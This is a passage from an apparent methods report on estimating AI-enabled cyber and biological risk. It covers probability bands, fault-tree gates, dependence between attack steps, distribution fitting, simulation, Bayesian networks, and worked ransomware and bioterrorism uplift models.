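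Bands save assessors a lot of work. Two assessors who put a probability at 2% and 6% don't need to resolve the difference, because both figures fall in the same band. Neither has to give a range, since the width of the band allows for limited precision. Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of accuracy. If assessors disagree by more than a band, they compare their assumptions and revise their estimates. The team then records the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. SaferAI's equal weighting does not include this safeguard. But taking the highest estimate tends to raise the result as the team grows, because a larger team is more likely to include someone with an extreme view.

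The bands hide large differences. An outcome with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing 700 people falls in the same pair of bands as one with nearly a one-in-100 chance of killing almost 40,000. Both have a risk level of 5, but the first has about 0.7 expected deaths and the second about 400. The bands also don't show how sure the assessor is. Someone with good evidence for a probability of 3% and someone who thinks it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 50% may record the same band.

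This makes bands a poor tool for measuring uplift. In the biosecurity survey, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, which crosses a boundary at 1%. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the risk level would rise from 6 to 7. The same fivefold increase from 0.15% to 0.75% would have left the level at 6. A developer could release several models in a row that each doubled a risk, and the first few might leave the level unchanged.

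Rounding also causes more trouble the earlier it happens. If an assessor records only that each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand, a range that covers three likelihood bands. The assessor can avoid this by estimating each step as a number, even a rough one, and choosing a band only for the whole scenario.

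## Combining the parts into an overall estimate

Once every factor has a value and a range, the assessor has to combine them into one figure. The arithmetic is short, but it has to account for how the factors are related. The same five estimates can give a 3% or a 30% chance that an attack succeeds, depending on whether attackers who succeed at one step also tend to succeed at the others.

### Steps and routes

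SaferAI's models join the parts of an attack with three kinds of gate. An AND gate joins steps that must all succeed:

P(all succeed) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each *p* is the chance of success for an attacker who has completed the earlier steps. If 44% of attackers get into a network and half of those run their program, 22% do both.

An OR gate joins routes that an attacker can try one after another or at the same time:

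P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a stolen password works 30% of the time and a software flaw 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44).

Murray and colleagues add a CHOICE gate for cases in which trying one route rules out the others. An intruder might be able to send stolen data out over the network or have an insider carry it out, but trying one could expose the other. The chance of success is then an average, weighted by the share *w* of attackers who choose each route:

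P(the chosen route works) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If 60% of attackers try a password and succeed 30% of the time, and 40% try a software flaw and succeed 20% of the time, the overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 26%. AI can change which method attackers choose as well as how often each method works. If it raises the success rate for software flaws from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises to 42% with the same split of attackers, or to 60% if they all switch to software flaws.

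The OR formula assumes that the routes are independent, meaning that failing on one doesn't change the chance of succeeding on the next. If a failed password attempt alerts the company and cuts the second route's chance of success from 20% to 10%, the overall chance of success is 30% + 70% × 10% = 37%, not 44%.

Treating routes that share a step as independent can overstate the risk. Suppose there are ten independent ways into a network, each with a 30% chance of working, and that the company's antivirus software then either blocks the attacker's program or doesn't, with equal probability, whichever way the attacker came in. At least one way in works 97% of the time, so the attack succeeds about 49% of the time. An assessor who gave each complete route a 15% chance and combined the ten with an OR gate would get 80%, because that calculation counts ten separate chances to get past the same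 antivirus software. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating each shared step only once.

### Routes that nobody has listed

An assessor can treat everything missing from the model as one more route through the OR gate. Specialists call this a leak term. If the known routes together succeed 2% of the time and the unknown ones 3%, and the two are independent, the total is

1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.03) = 4.94%

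Here the leak term more than doubles the estimate and also changes the uplift. If AI doubles the chance of the known routes to 4% and leaves the others unchanged, the total rises to 6.9%, an increase of 39%. A model without the term, like SaferAI's, would show the risk doubling. If AI doubles the chance of the unknown routes too, the total almost doubles, but the assessor then has to judge how much AI helps with methods nobody has described.

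The 3% for unlisted routes can sometimes be estimated from records. If 5% of attacks of this kind succeed, and 2% succeed by the listed routes, then about 3% succeed by unlisted ones. An unprecedented attack has no recorded success rate, so the figure is a judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for dangers that nobody can foresee. Putting a number in the formula at least shows how large that buffer is and lets critics substitute their own.

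### When steps depend on one another

Suppose an attack has five steps and attackers succeed at each one half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.5⁵ = 3.1% of the time. Now suppose that half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

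0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

Nearly all the unskilled attackers drop out early, so those who reach the later steps are mostly skilled. The table shows how this changes the success rate.

| Step | All attackers | Attackers who completed the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3.1% if multiplied | 29.5% |

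One fix is to ask experts for the figures in the last column. SaferAI's experts estimate each step on the condition that the previous one succeeded. Murray and colleagues argue that this is enough, because an attacker who has failed at any earlier step cannot succeed overall. That is correct if the experts consider only attackers who have passed every earlier step. But an expert who takes the question literally would consider everyone able to pass the previous step, and would give 82% for each of the last four steps. The product would then be 23%, which is still too low.

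The other repair is to add the shared cause to the model as a parent variable. The assessor estimates every step separately for skilled and unskilled attackers, multiplies within each group, and averages the two results. This also gives 29.5%. It takes twice as many estimates, but lets the assessor see which attackers AI helps. If AI raises the unskilled attackers' chance at each step from 10% to 50%, the overall chance of success rises only from 29.5% to 31.1%, because unskilled attackers still rarely complete all five steps. An assessor who treated the steps as independent would use the average chance per step, which rises from 50% to 70%, and would conclude that the attack had become more than five times as likely to succeed, going from 3.1% (0.5⁵) to 16.8% (0.7⁵). Ignoring dependence can therefore underestimate the risk and greatly overestimate how much AI adds to it.

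SaferAI's models already account for some shared causes. Each scenario limits the attacker's skill to a range, and the experts estimate every factor for the same level of AI ability. The remaining shared causes vary within a scenario, such as how careful a gang is compared with others at the same skill level, or how well a company is run.

If the assessor knows the success rate of each step but nothing about how they are related, the total can still only lie within certain limits:

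p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. For five steps at 50% each, the limits are 0% and 50%. The overall probability is 50% if the same half of attackers succeed at every step, and 0% if every attacker fails at least one step. An assessor who is confident that success at one step never makes success at the others less likely can raise the lower limit to 3.1%, the figure for independent steps. For five steps at 90% each, the limits are 50% and 90%, a range narrow enough to be useful.

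For alternative routes, the total probability lies between the largest single probability and the sum of all the probabilities. In the example with the leak term, it must be between 3% and 5%, so assuming independence hardly matters. The assumption matters far more for long chains of uncertain steps. Wisakanto and colleagues cite probability bounds analysis, an established method for carrying such ranges through a calculation, as a precedent for their own broad bands.

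### Why best guesses should not be multiplied

An expert who gives a best guess usually means the single most likely value, which statisticians call the mode. For a lopsided distribution, the mode can be far from the average. SaferAI describes uncertain quantities with the PERT distribution, a smooth curve defined by a minimum *a*, a mode *m* and a maximum *b*. Its average is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

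With a minimum of 0, a best guess of 10 and a maximum of 100, the mean is 140 / 6 = 23.3. The long tail of high values raises the mean to more than twice the best guess.

The gap widens with each additional factor. The best guesses for three independent factors with this distribution multiply to 1,000, but the average of their product is about 12,700. Murray and colleagues call it "statistically unsound" to combine modes directly, because the result does not correspond to any meaningful feature of the total. They still ask experts for the mode, because studies of expert judgement suggest that people report it more naturally and accurately than other values. They then use it to fit a full distribution.

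For a probability, they fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve that cannot go below 0% or above 100%. For a quantity, they set the mode of a PERT distribution to the best guess and use a program to find the minimum and maximum that best match the expert's range. For the expert whose best guess is that a gang makes 30 attacks a year, with 70% confidence that the true average is between 15 and 80, a PERT distribution from 0 to 170 fits quite well, since 73% of it lies in that range. Its mean is about 48, 60% above the best guess. That mean depends heavily on the maximum of 170, which the expert never mentioned, so it is worth showing the expert the fitted curve before using it.

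### Drawing one expert at a time

SaferAI combines the factors by Monte Carlo simulation. For each draw, the program picks one expert at random and takes a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.

Taking all the estimates in each draw from one expert preserves the links between them. Suppose one expert expects 10 gangs with a 5% success rate, and another expects 40 gangs with a 15% success rate. If each gang attacks once, the first expects 0.5 successful attacks and the second 6, an average of 3.25. If the program instead picked an expert at random for each estimate, it would sometimes pair 10 gangs with 15% or 40 gangs with 5%. The average would fall to 2.5, and the result would partly reflect combinations that neither expert believes.

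The program does not capture every link of this kind. An expert who guesses too high at one step probably does so at others, but the program can draw a high value from that expert's range for one step and a low value for the next, so the total will look more certain than it should. Murray and colleagues also leave out the link between success and the number of attackers, although they expect a more successful type of attack to attract more gangs. As with the two experts, if high values of two factors occur together, the average of the product is larger than the product of the averages.

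### Reading the result

SaferAI's experts give ranges for averages, so the spread of the distribution shows how unsure they are about the *average* annual harm, not how much harm would vary from year to year. If everyone agreed that a certain attack happens once in 100 years and costs $10 billion, the distribution would be a single spike at $100 million, even though the damage would be zero in most years and $10 billion in a year with an attack. "A 5% probability of more than $1 billion a year" therefore means a 5% chance that the long-run average is that high.

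A two-level simulation can separate uncertainty about the factors from random variation between years. The outer level draws a possible value for each factor, such as a frequency of one attack in 100 years, and the inner level simulates many individual years with those values. Murray and colleagues list this as an extension that they left out to keep the models simple.

The mean of a lopsided result can also be far from a typical draw. If nine draws in ten give $10 million and the tenth gives $1 billion, the mean is $109 million. In the human experts' estimate for ransomware against small companies, the mean lies above the entire middle half of the results, so a minority of very high draws largely determines it. Reporting only the median would hide the danger from those draws, but the mean alone doesn't show how few of them there are.

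A change in the mean may not reflect a change in anyone's best guess. In SaferAI's models of state espionage and of ransomware against large companies, the expected harm was lower with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. One reason was that the language model simulating the experts allowed for the possibility that AI tools would mislead attackers and slow them down. Another was that its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges. For example, if a range of 0 to 100 with a best guess of 10 changes to a range of 5 to 25 with a best guess of 12, the best guess rises by 20% but the PERT mean falls from 23.3 to 13. Assessors can avoid this artefact by estimating how much AI changes each factor and applying that change to the baseline distribution, instead of drawing a new distribution.

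Rare disasters also make estimation harder, particularly for the harm per attack. Murray and colleagues doubt that people can mentally account for extreme cases when they estimate an average, and recommend modelling those cases separately. If 98% of successful attacks cost an average of $1 million and 2% cost an average of $200 million, the overall average is just under $5 million. The rare cases account for four fifths of that, so an expert who pictured an ordinary attack would miss most of the harm.

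### A network for judging a threshold

SaferAI's event-chain models are simple Bayesian networks, with the AI system's benchmark level at the top and annual harm at the bottom. They contain only the numbers needed to estimate annual harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the models cannot be used to answer other questions about the attack, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that another did.

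*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network for judging whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. Its final variable is a level of risk (low, medium, high or intolerable) rather than a sum of money. The builders start from the wording of a threshold, break it into measurable variables, and give each one a few possible states. The paper's sample threshold concerns AI that changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond. For phishing, one variable is how much AI has increased the number of attacks. It has four states and could depend on which AI tools criminals can get and how well existing filters work.

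A small invented network shows what this makes possible. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an AI system writes phishing messages as well as an expert does, and a separate 50% chance that current filters are weak against such messages. The chance that the risk is intolerable is 50% if both are true, 10% if only one is, and zero if neither is. Overall it is

0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.3 × 10% = 15%

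where 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 are the chances of both, of expert messages only, and of weak filters only. If tests then show that the system does write expert messages, the 15% rises to 30%. The calculation also runs backwards. If the risk turns out to be intolerable, the chance that the filters are weak rises from 50% to 87%, which tells defenders where to look. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning. Changing one input at a time shows which variable matters most, and fixing several at once shows what a possible future would mean for the threshold.

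The team can update the network as new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. If an expert estimates a 30% success rate and the team counts this as 20 observations, the estimate is treated as 6 successes in 20 attacks. If records of 40 real attacks later show 20 successes, the combined estimate is 26 out of 60, or 43%. The team has to choose how many observations the expert's estimate counts for, and if a very confident expert is given a large number, the combined estimate can stay close to the expert's long after the records have begun to contradict it.

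This flexibility requires many more numbers. A variable needs a set of probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. Five influencing variables with four states each have 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. An OR gate needs only one number for each route, but it can't represent influences that strengthen or weaken one another. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that the arrows in a standard network cannot form a loop, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

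Bayesian networks can be combined with fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which they consider too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data. But SaferAI builds fragments of fault trees into its networks and runs Monte Carlo simulations on distributions from experts.

The more important difference between the two approaches is their output. An event chain gives an estimate in dollars a year, which a regulator can compare with a limit, and shows which step constrains the attacker. SaferAI's event chains leave out new defences, while Jackson and colleagues can include defences as variables. But their phishing network is an illustration, and a 30% chance of "intolerable" risk means little until someone defines that word and decides what probability should trigger action. Jackson and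 colleagues accept that where to draw this line is a question for society, not statistics. If a regulator defined "intolerable" as more than $10 billion of additional damage a year, a set of event chains could supply the estimate for that part of the network.

### Copulas and Markov chains

Sometimes an assessor knows that two factors rise and fall together without knowing why, and so has no parent variable to add. A copula describes the link on its own. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, explains the method, which rests on a result called Sklar's theorem. Any joint distribution *F* of several quantities can be separated into the individual distributions F₁ to Fₙ and a copula *C* that ties them together:

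F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

In a simulation, the program first draws a percentile for each factor from the copula, so that a high percentile for one tends to come with a high percentile for another. It then converts each percentile into a value using that factor's own distribution, which leaves the experts' individual estimates unchanged. The most common type, the Gaussian copula, is based on the bell curve. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the five 50% steps, it raises the chance of completing them all from 3.1% to 16.7%.

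The correlation and the type of copula are hard to choose. A Gaussian copula correlates the factors' ordinary values but makes it unlikely that several factors will be extreme at once, while other types make this more likely. There is rarely enough data on AI-assisted attacks to decide between them. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyber models for simplicity.

A Markov chain suits a process that moves between a few distinct states. It can represent the partial successes that a simple chain of steps leaves out. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Suppose an intruder starts unnoticed. At each stage, an unnoticed intruder has an 80% chance of staying unnoticed, a 15% chance of raising suspicion and a 5% chance of being thrown out. An intruder under suspicion has a 50% chance of being thrown out and otherwise stays inside under suspicion. After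 three stages, 51% of intruders are still unnoticed, 19% are inside but under suspicion, and 29% are out. An assessor who saw that 95% remain inside after the first stage, and assumed the same rate for the other two, would expect only 14% to be out.

Perrier tries both methods on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. In the simulations, AI usually performs better at a stage but occasionally fails badly. For the total cost or delay, the table gives the average, the value at risk (the level the total stays below 95% of the time) and the expected shortfall (the average of the worst 5% of cases).

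| Method | Stages using AI | Mean | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All three | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Picking | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All three | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, using AI at every stage lowers the value at risk by 29% but raises the expected shortfall by 25%. The worst outcomes become more severe, which the value at risk alone would not show. With the Markov chain, AI makes every measure worse, including the average, which it lowers with the copula. All the inputs are invented, so these results are not evidence about real warehouses, but they show how much an estimate can depend on how an assessor combines the parts. The copula total also appears to add a forecasting error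 in percent to picking and delivery times, so that an error in one direction cancels a delay. An assessor has to put the results of different stages in the same unit before adding them up.

### Adding up scenarios

Expected losses from different scenarios can be added together, even if the scenarios are linked, as long as no loss is counted twice. For example, if three scenarios have expected losses of $50 million, $120 million and $30 million a year, the total expected loss is $200 million a year.

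Other measures do not add up in this way. Imagine two independent scenarios, each with a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of damage in a year and otherwise causing none. The value at risk at the 95% level is zero for each, because each has a 96% chance of causing no damage. But the chance that at least one causes damage is 7.8%, so the value at risk for the pair is $1 billion. An assessor has to simulate the scenarios together and calculate the measure from the combined distribution.

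A decision maker may care more about the chance of at least one catastrophe than about the average loss. The OR formula gives this chance for independent scenarios. Nine scenarios with a 2% chance each have a 16.6% chance of producing at least one event, slightly less than the sum of 18%. The same formula converts the chance of success per attempt into a yearly probability. If 10 groups each make five attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

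If all nine scenarios depend on criminals getting hold of the same AI system, the events will tend to happen together or not at all. The expected loss stays the same, but the chance of at least one event falls and the chance of several in the same year rises. Having several in the same year may be the worst outcome, because emergency services and insurers would have to deal with them all at once.

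Double counting is most likely when one crime enables another. SaferAI counts the ransomware losses from stolen logins in its model of the thieves who sell them. Its ransomware models are too narrow to include these losses, but would include them if the team widened the models to cover every way attackers gain access. Suppose stolen logins lead to $300 million of ransomware losses, and a wider ransomware model gives a total of $1 billion that already includes them. Adding the two gives $1.3 billion, which counts the $300 million twice. Murray and colleagues suggest chaining such models, so that the number of logins sold becomes an input to the ransomware model and the losses are counted only once, at the end of the chain.

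Attackers can also move between scenarios. If better AI tools lead 20 gangs to switch from flooding websites with traffic to ransomware, the drop in flooding attacks partly offsets the rise in ransomware. Experts who estimate each scenario separately may add these gangs to the ransomware estimate without subtracting them from the estimate for flooding attacks.

To scale up from one scenario to its whole class, the assessor needs the scenario's share of the class's present harm and an estimate of how AI affects the rest of the class. Suppose a scenario causes $200 million of harm a year, a quarter of the $800 million for its class, and AI raises the scenario's harm by 60%. Applying 60% to the whole class gives an increase of $480 million a year. If AI raises the harm from the other three quarters by only 10%, the actual increase is $120 million + $60 million = $180 million.

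Adding across kinds of harm is harder still, because it requires putting a price on deaths. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid this with a report card that gives each category of aspects its own risk level. These levels can't be added, because each step up the scale multiplies the risk by a large factor, so setting a limit on total harm still requires numbers in a common unit.

### Averaging several models

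An assessor who keeps several models of the same scenario, as the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues suggests, can combine their results in the way that forecasters do for weather and epidemics. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's estimate Pₖ receives a weight wₖ that reflects how well it has predicted events so far:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

The weights given to different models of an AI catastrophe have to come from judgement about which assumptions are more realistic, because these models don't have thousands of past forecasts to be scored on, as weather models do. If two models give risks of 1% and 0.01%, their average with equal weights is just over 0.5%. Almost all of that comes from the higher estimate, so halving that model's weight would almost halve the overall estimate.

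The models also need to differ in the evidence they use and the scenarios they cover. If four teams use the same experts and benchmarks, and all leave out the same route of attack, their agreement is little evidence that the estimate is right. The models must also estimate the same quantity, since a yearly average in dollars cannot be averaged with a probability of "intolerable" risk.

When two models disagree, the reason they disagree may be more useful than the average of their estimates. For the attack with five steps, a model that treats the steps as independent gives 3.1%, and one that assumes two kinds of attacker gives 29.5%. Someone who finds both equally plausible and has to decide today should use the average, 16.3%. But the models differ only in whether attackers vary in skill, and a team that can find out from incident records whether they do will end up close to one figure or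 the other.

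## Two worked models: ransomware and biological attack

SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small companies has 14 uncertain factors, and records of real crimes provide evidence about many of them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, models a kind of attack that has never happened, using only six such factors. Both models estimate expected yearly harm with and without AI, and enough of their numbers are published for a reader to redo the multiplication.

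### Ransomware without AI

In SaferAI's scenario, gangs of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their systems and demand payment. The table gives the most likely value of each factor without AI, with the AI of late 2025, and with a system that can solve the hardest of the tasks taken from each benchmark. The bold rows are calculated from the unrounded values of the other rows.

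| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Finding targets and preparing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the malicious program | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 85% | 85% |
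| Spreading to other computers | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Keeping contact with the program | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Locking the victim's systems | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| **Chance that every stage succeeds** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
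| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| **Average cost per success** | **$815,000** | **$915,000** | **$947,000** |
| **Product of all factors, per year** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |

The baseline calculation is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $815,000 ≈ $104 million a year

Murray and colleagues report $102 million because they round the cost per successful attack to $0.8 million. With or without this rounding, the model implies about 128 successful attacks a year. Recovery costs make up four fifths of the damage, so an AI system that only helped gangs extract bigger ransoms would have a limited effect on the total.

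Some of these inputs are much weaker than others. The count of ten gangs, for example, depends partly on the assumption that 40% of gangs both steal and lock data. In the team's sources, the share of ransomware cases that involve stolen data ranges from 30% to 96%. The team chose 40% because the source for that figure came closest to measuring what they needed. If the right share were 80%, there would be 20 gangs and the total would double.

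The team estimated the number of attempts per year in three ways. The working time an attack takes suggests 150. Dividing the number of known victims by a success rate of about 10% suggests 350, and the income a gang needs to keep its members motivated suggests 400. The team settled on 200, mainly because of the working time. But both higher estimates depend on the 10% success rate, and using the 6.4% calculated in the model would raise them to about 550 and 625.

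The recovery cost comes from a yearly survey by the security company Sophos. Companies answer about their most significant ransomware attack, so the figure may overstate the average cost. It also varies widely from year to year. The previous year's figure for companies of this size was $1.5 million, which would have doubled the model's total.

Murray and colleagues checked the model's ransom figures separately. The ten gangs collect about $21 million a year and have about 100 members, out of roughly 3,000 people the team assumes work in ransomware. If the rest earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put the total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures are close for a model this rough, but the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs.

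### Ransomware with AI

The values with AI come from SaferAI's language model playing five experts. The team did not ask for estimates of AI's effect on stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time, so the table keeps those at their baseline values. Three entries get slightly worse for the attacker between the AI of late 2025 and the AI that solves both benchmarks: running the malicious program, the chance that the victim pays, and the ransom. These changes are examples of the inconsistency the team found in the language model's answers.

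Multiplied out, the most likely values rise 2.4-fold with the AI of late 2025 and 5.3-fold with AI that solves both benchmarks. This is useful for seeing where the increase comes from, but like any product of best guesses, it is a poor estimate of the total. The team's own totals come from 100,000 simulated draws:

| | Most likely total | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI of late 2025 | $103 million | $9 million to $1.7 billion |
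| AI that solves both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The $103 million here is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so their closeness does not mean that the AI of late 2025 makes no difference. Low values of several factors lower the peak. With the AI of late 2025, for example, the simulated chance of success peaks at only 1.6%, although the best guesses for the stages multiply to 10.4%. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring uplift as one simulated average divided by another.

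They also calculate how much of the change each factor accounts for. They use Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. In a model that multiplies its factors, this reduces to comparing logarithms:

share of factor i = ln(rᵢ) / Σ |ln(rⱼ)|

where rᵢ is the factor's value with AI divided by its value without. For the AI of late 2025, the best guesses in the table give ratios of 1.20 for gangs, 1.08 for attempts, 1.63 for the chance of success and 1.12 for cost. The chance of success therefore accounts for 57% of the increase and the number of gangs for 21%. With AI that solves both benchmarks, the shares are 44% and 34%, as more gangs take up the crime. The team applies the formula to averages instead of best guesses, so its own shares differ somewhat.

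According to the language model's best guesses, the AI of late 2025 helps attackers most at the stage of running the malicious program. SaferAI's analysis of the human experts' answers instead attributes most of the gain in success to the stage of gaining administrator rights. Part of this difference may arise because SaferAI's analysis uses averages rather than best guesses. The two sets of estimates would still lead a defender to choose different safeguards, even though their probabilities are within 6% of each other on average.

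The top of the range for the late-2025 total is about 200 times the bottom, and no single factor accounts for this spread. The 90% range spans a factor of 34 for the chance of success, 16 for gangs, 8 for attempts and 7 for recovery cost. Combining these as independent uncertainties gives almost exactly the factor of 200 that the simulation produced. Even if the chance of success were known exactly, the total would still span a factor of about 50. Murray and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by applying a different measure of sensitivity to all nine of their models.

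The human experts' estimates of the increases were much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. Their distribution also has a longer tail of very high losses, which grows as the AI improves, while the language model's uncertainty stays about the same. The human estimates seem more sensible here, since nobody has yet seen what criminals would do with a far better system. The totals above may therefore be much too low. This is the only scenario with human estimates of AI's effect, so it is unknown whether the other eight have the same problem.

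### Results across the nine scenarios

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios. The exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the language model's narrower ranges pulled down the averages. Expected harm rose most for deceptive business emails. According to the simulated experts, AI was already good at personalising messages and researching their recipients.

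AI that solves both benchmarks raised the risk again. For sabotage of large infrastructure facilities, the simulated experts expected a more abrupt increase. They thought the systems of late 2025 could give little help with sophisticated break-ins, but a system that could solve the benchmarks could probably carry out real ones. If that is right, extending the trend from weaker systems would underestimate the risk.

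No factor dominates across the scenarios, and one that accounts for much of the increase in one scenario can have almost no effect, or a negative one, in another. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts expected limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest to hold attackers back. There is also no clear relation between an attacker's skill and the uplift. This is evidence against the common assumption that AI mainly helps beginners, but it is weak because the estimates came from simulated experts.

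The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims. For ransomware, there was little sign of this, since most of the additional gangs and successful attacks targeted small companies. For sabotage, more attackers went after large facilities as the AI improved, but successful attacks increased faster against small ones.

Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. Even comparisons need some care, because changing the width of the language model's ranges turned an increase into a decrease in some scenarios, and could also change the scenarios' ranking.

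### An epidemic in six factors

Righetti models one person, or a very small group, who makes a virus and releases it to cause an epidemic. States, larger organisations and agents that do not spread from person to person are outside the model. He multiplies six factors:

expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

*A* is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. *L* is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and *O* is the share of those who could also overcome real-world obstacles such as law enforcement. *R* is the share who would try in a given year. *E* is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and *D* is the number of deaths if it does.

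He then asks how the result would change if AI crossed two thresholds. The first is that, in a randomised trial, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. The second is that AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. Arrows in the table mark the values that change.

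| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: could overcome the obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per 100 years | 0.60 → 1.21 | 0.16 → 3.43 | 0.05 → 1.04 |

(His summary table describes the third row as the share who are caught or stopped, but his text and totals treat it as the share who succeed.)

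The last row adds up to 0.81 attacks per 100 years without AI and 5.68 with it. Righetti puts *E* at 20%, so the chance of an epidemic is

without AI: 0.81% × 20% = 0.16% a year

with AI: 5.68% × 20% = 1.14% a year

His simulations, which use ranges, give 0.15% and 1.05%, also a sevenfold increase. Biology PhDs carry out about three quarters of the attacks without AI, but with AI most come from the graduates, who outnumber the PhDs by more than a hundred to one.

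The trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among graduates. The rest are Righetti's judgements about what would follow. Adding the changes one at a time shows how much they matter:

| Change added | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for PhDs and others | 0.69% |
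| More graduates and others try | 1.14% |

So the hypothetical trial result alone would triple the risk, and the assumptions around it more than double it again. The assumptions are reasonable, because a system that helps graduates would probably help PhDs too, and people may be more willing to try something that looks achievable. Righetti points out that a model without such interactions could badly underestimate the risk, but he expects them to be hard to measure.

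The second threshold does not affect the calculation, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI helps with planning, but the people it newly enables to do the laboratory work are less capable on average than those who could do it without AI.

Differences in persistence also complicate estimating *L* from a trial. Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of work would put in three. The trial he describes lasts three months, so its result would overstate the effect of AI if its participants were more persistent than real attackers.

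### From epidemics to deaths

Righetti bases his figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic on the history of natural pandemics. Multiplying his other estimates by this figure gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year without AI and 28,000 with it, but he reports 2,000 and 14,000. The reported figures appear to be medians of the simulated results, since he describes 2,000 as the median elsewhere in his report.

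This makes a large difference to anyone who wants the average. Righetti's 90% range without AI runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a multiplicative scale), a median of 2,000 implies an average of about 8,000. With AI, the range is 1,200 to 305,000, and the same assumption gives an average of about 58,000. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per life. The averages would differ by about 50,000 deaths, or more than $400 billion at the same value per life.

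Even the average death toll depends on how the analyst treats the very worst epidemics. Righetti compared several estimates of how deadly an epidemic would be, and most gave an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people cut the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

He also considers a third threshold, at which AI helps to discover a dangerous new virus. He raises *E* to 30% and *D* to 10 million, and reports an epidemic risk of 1.3% a year and 52,000 expected deaths. The probability hardly changes but expected deaths almost quadruple, so a company that tracked only the chance of an attack would miss most of the change.

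### How many people would try

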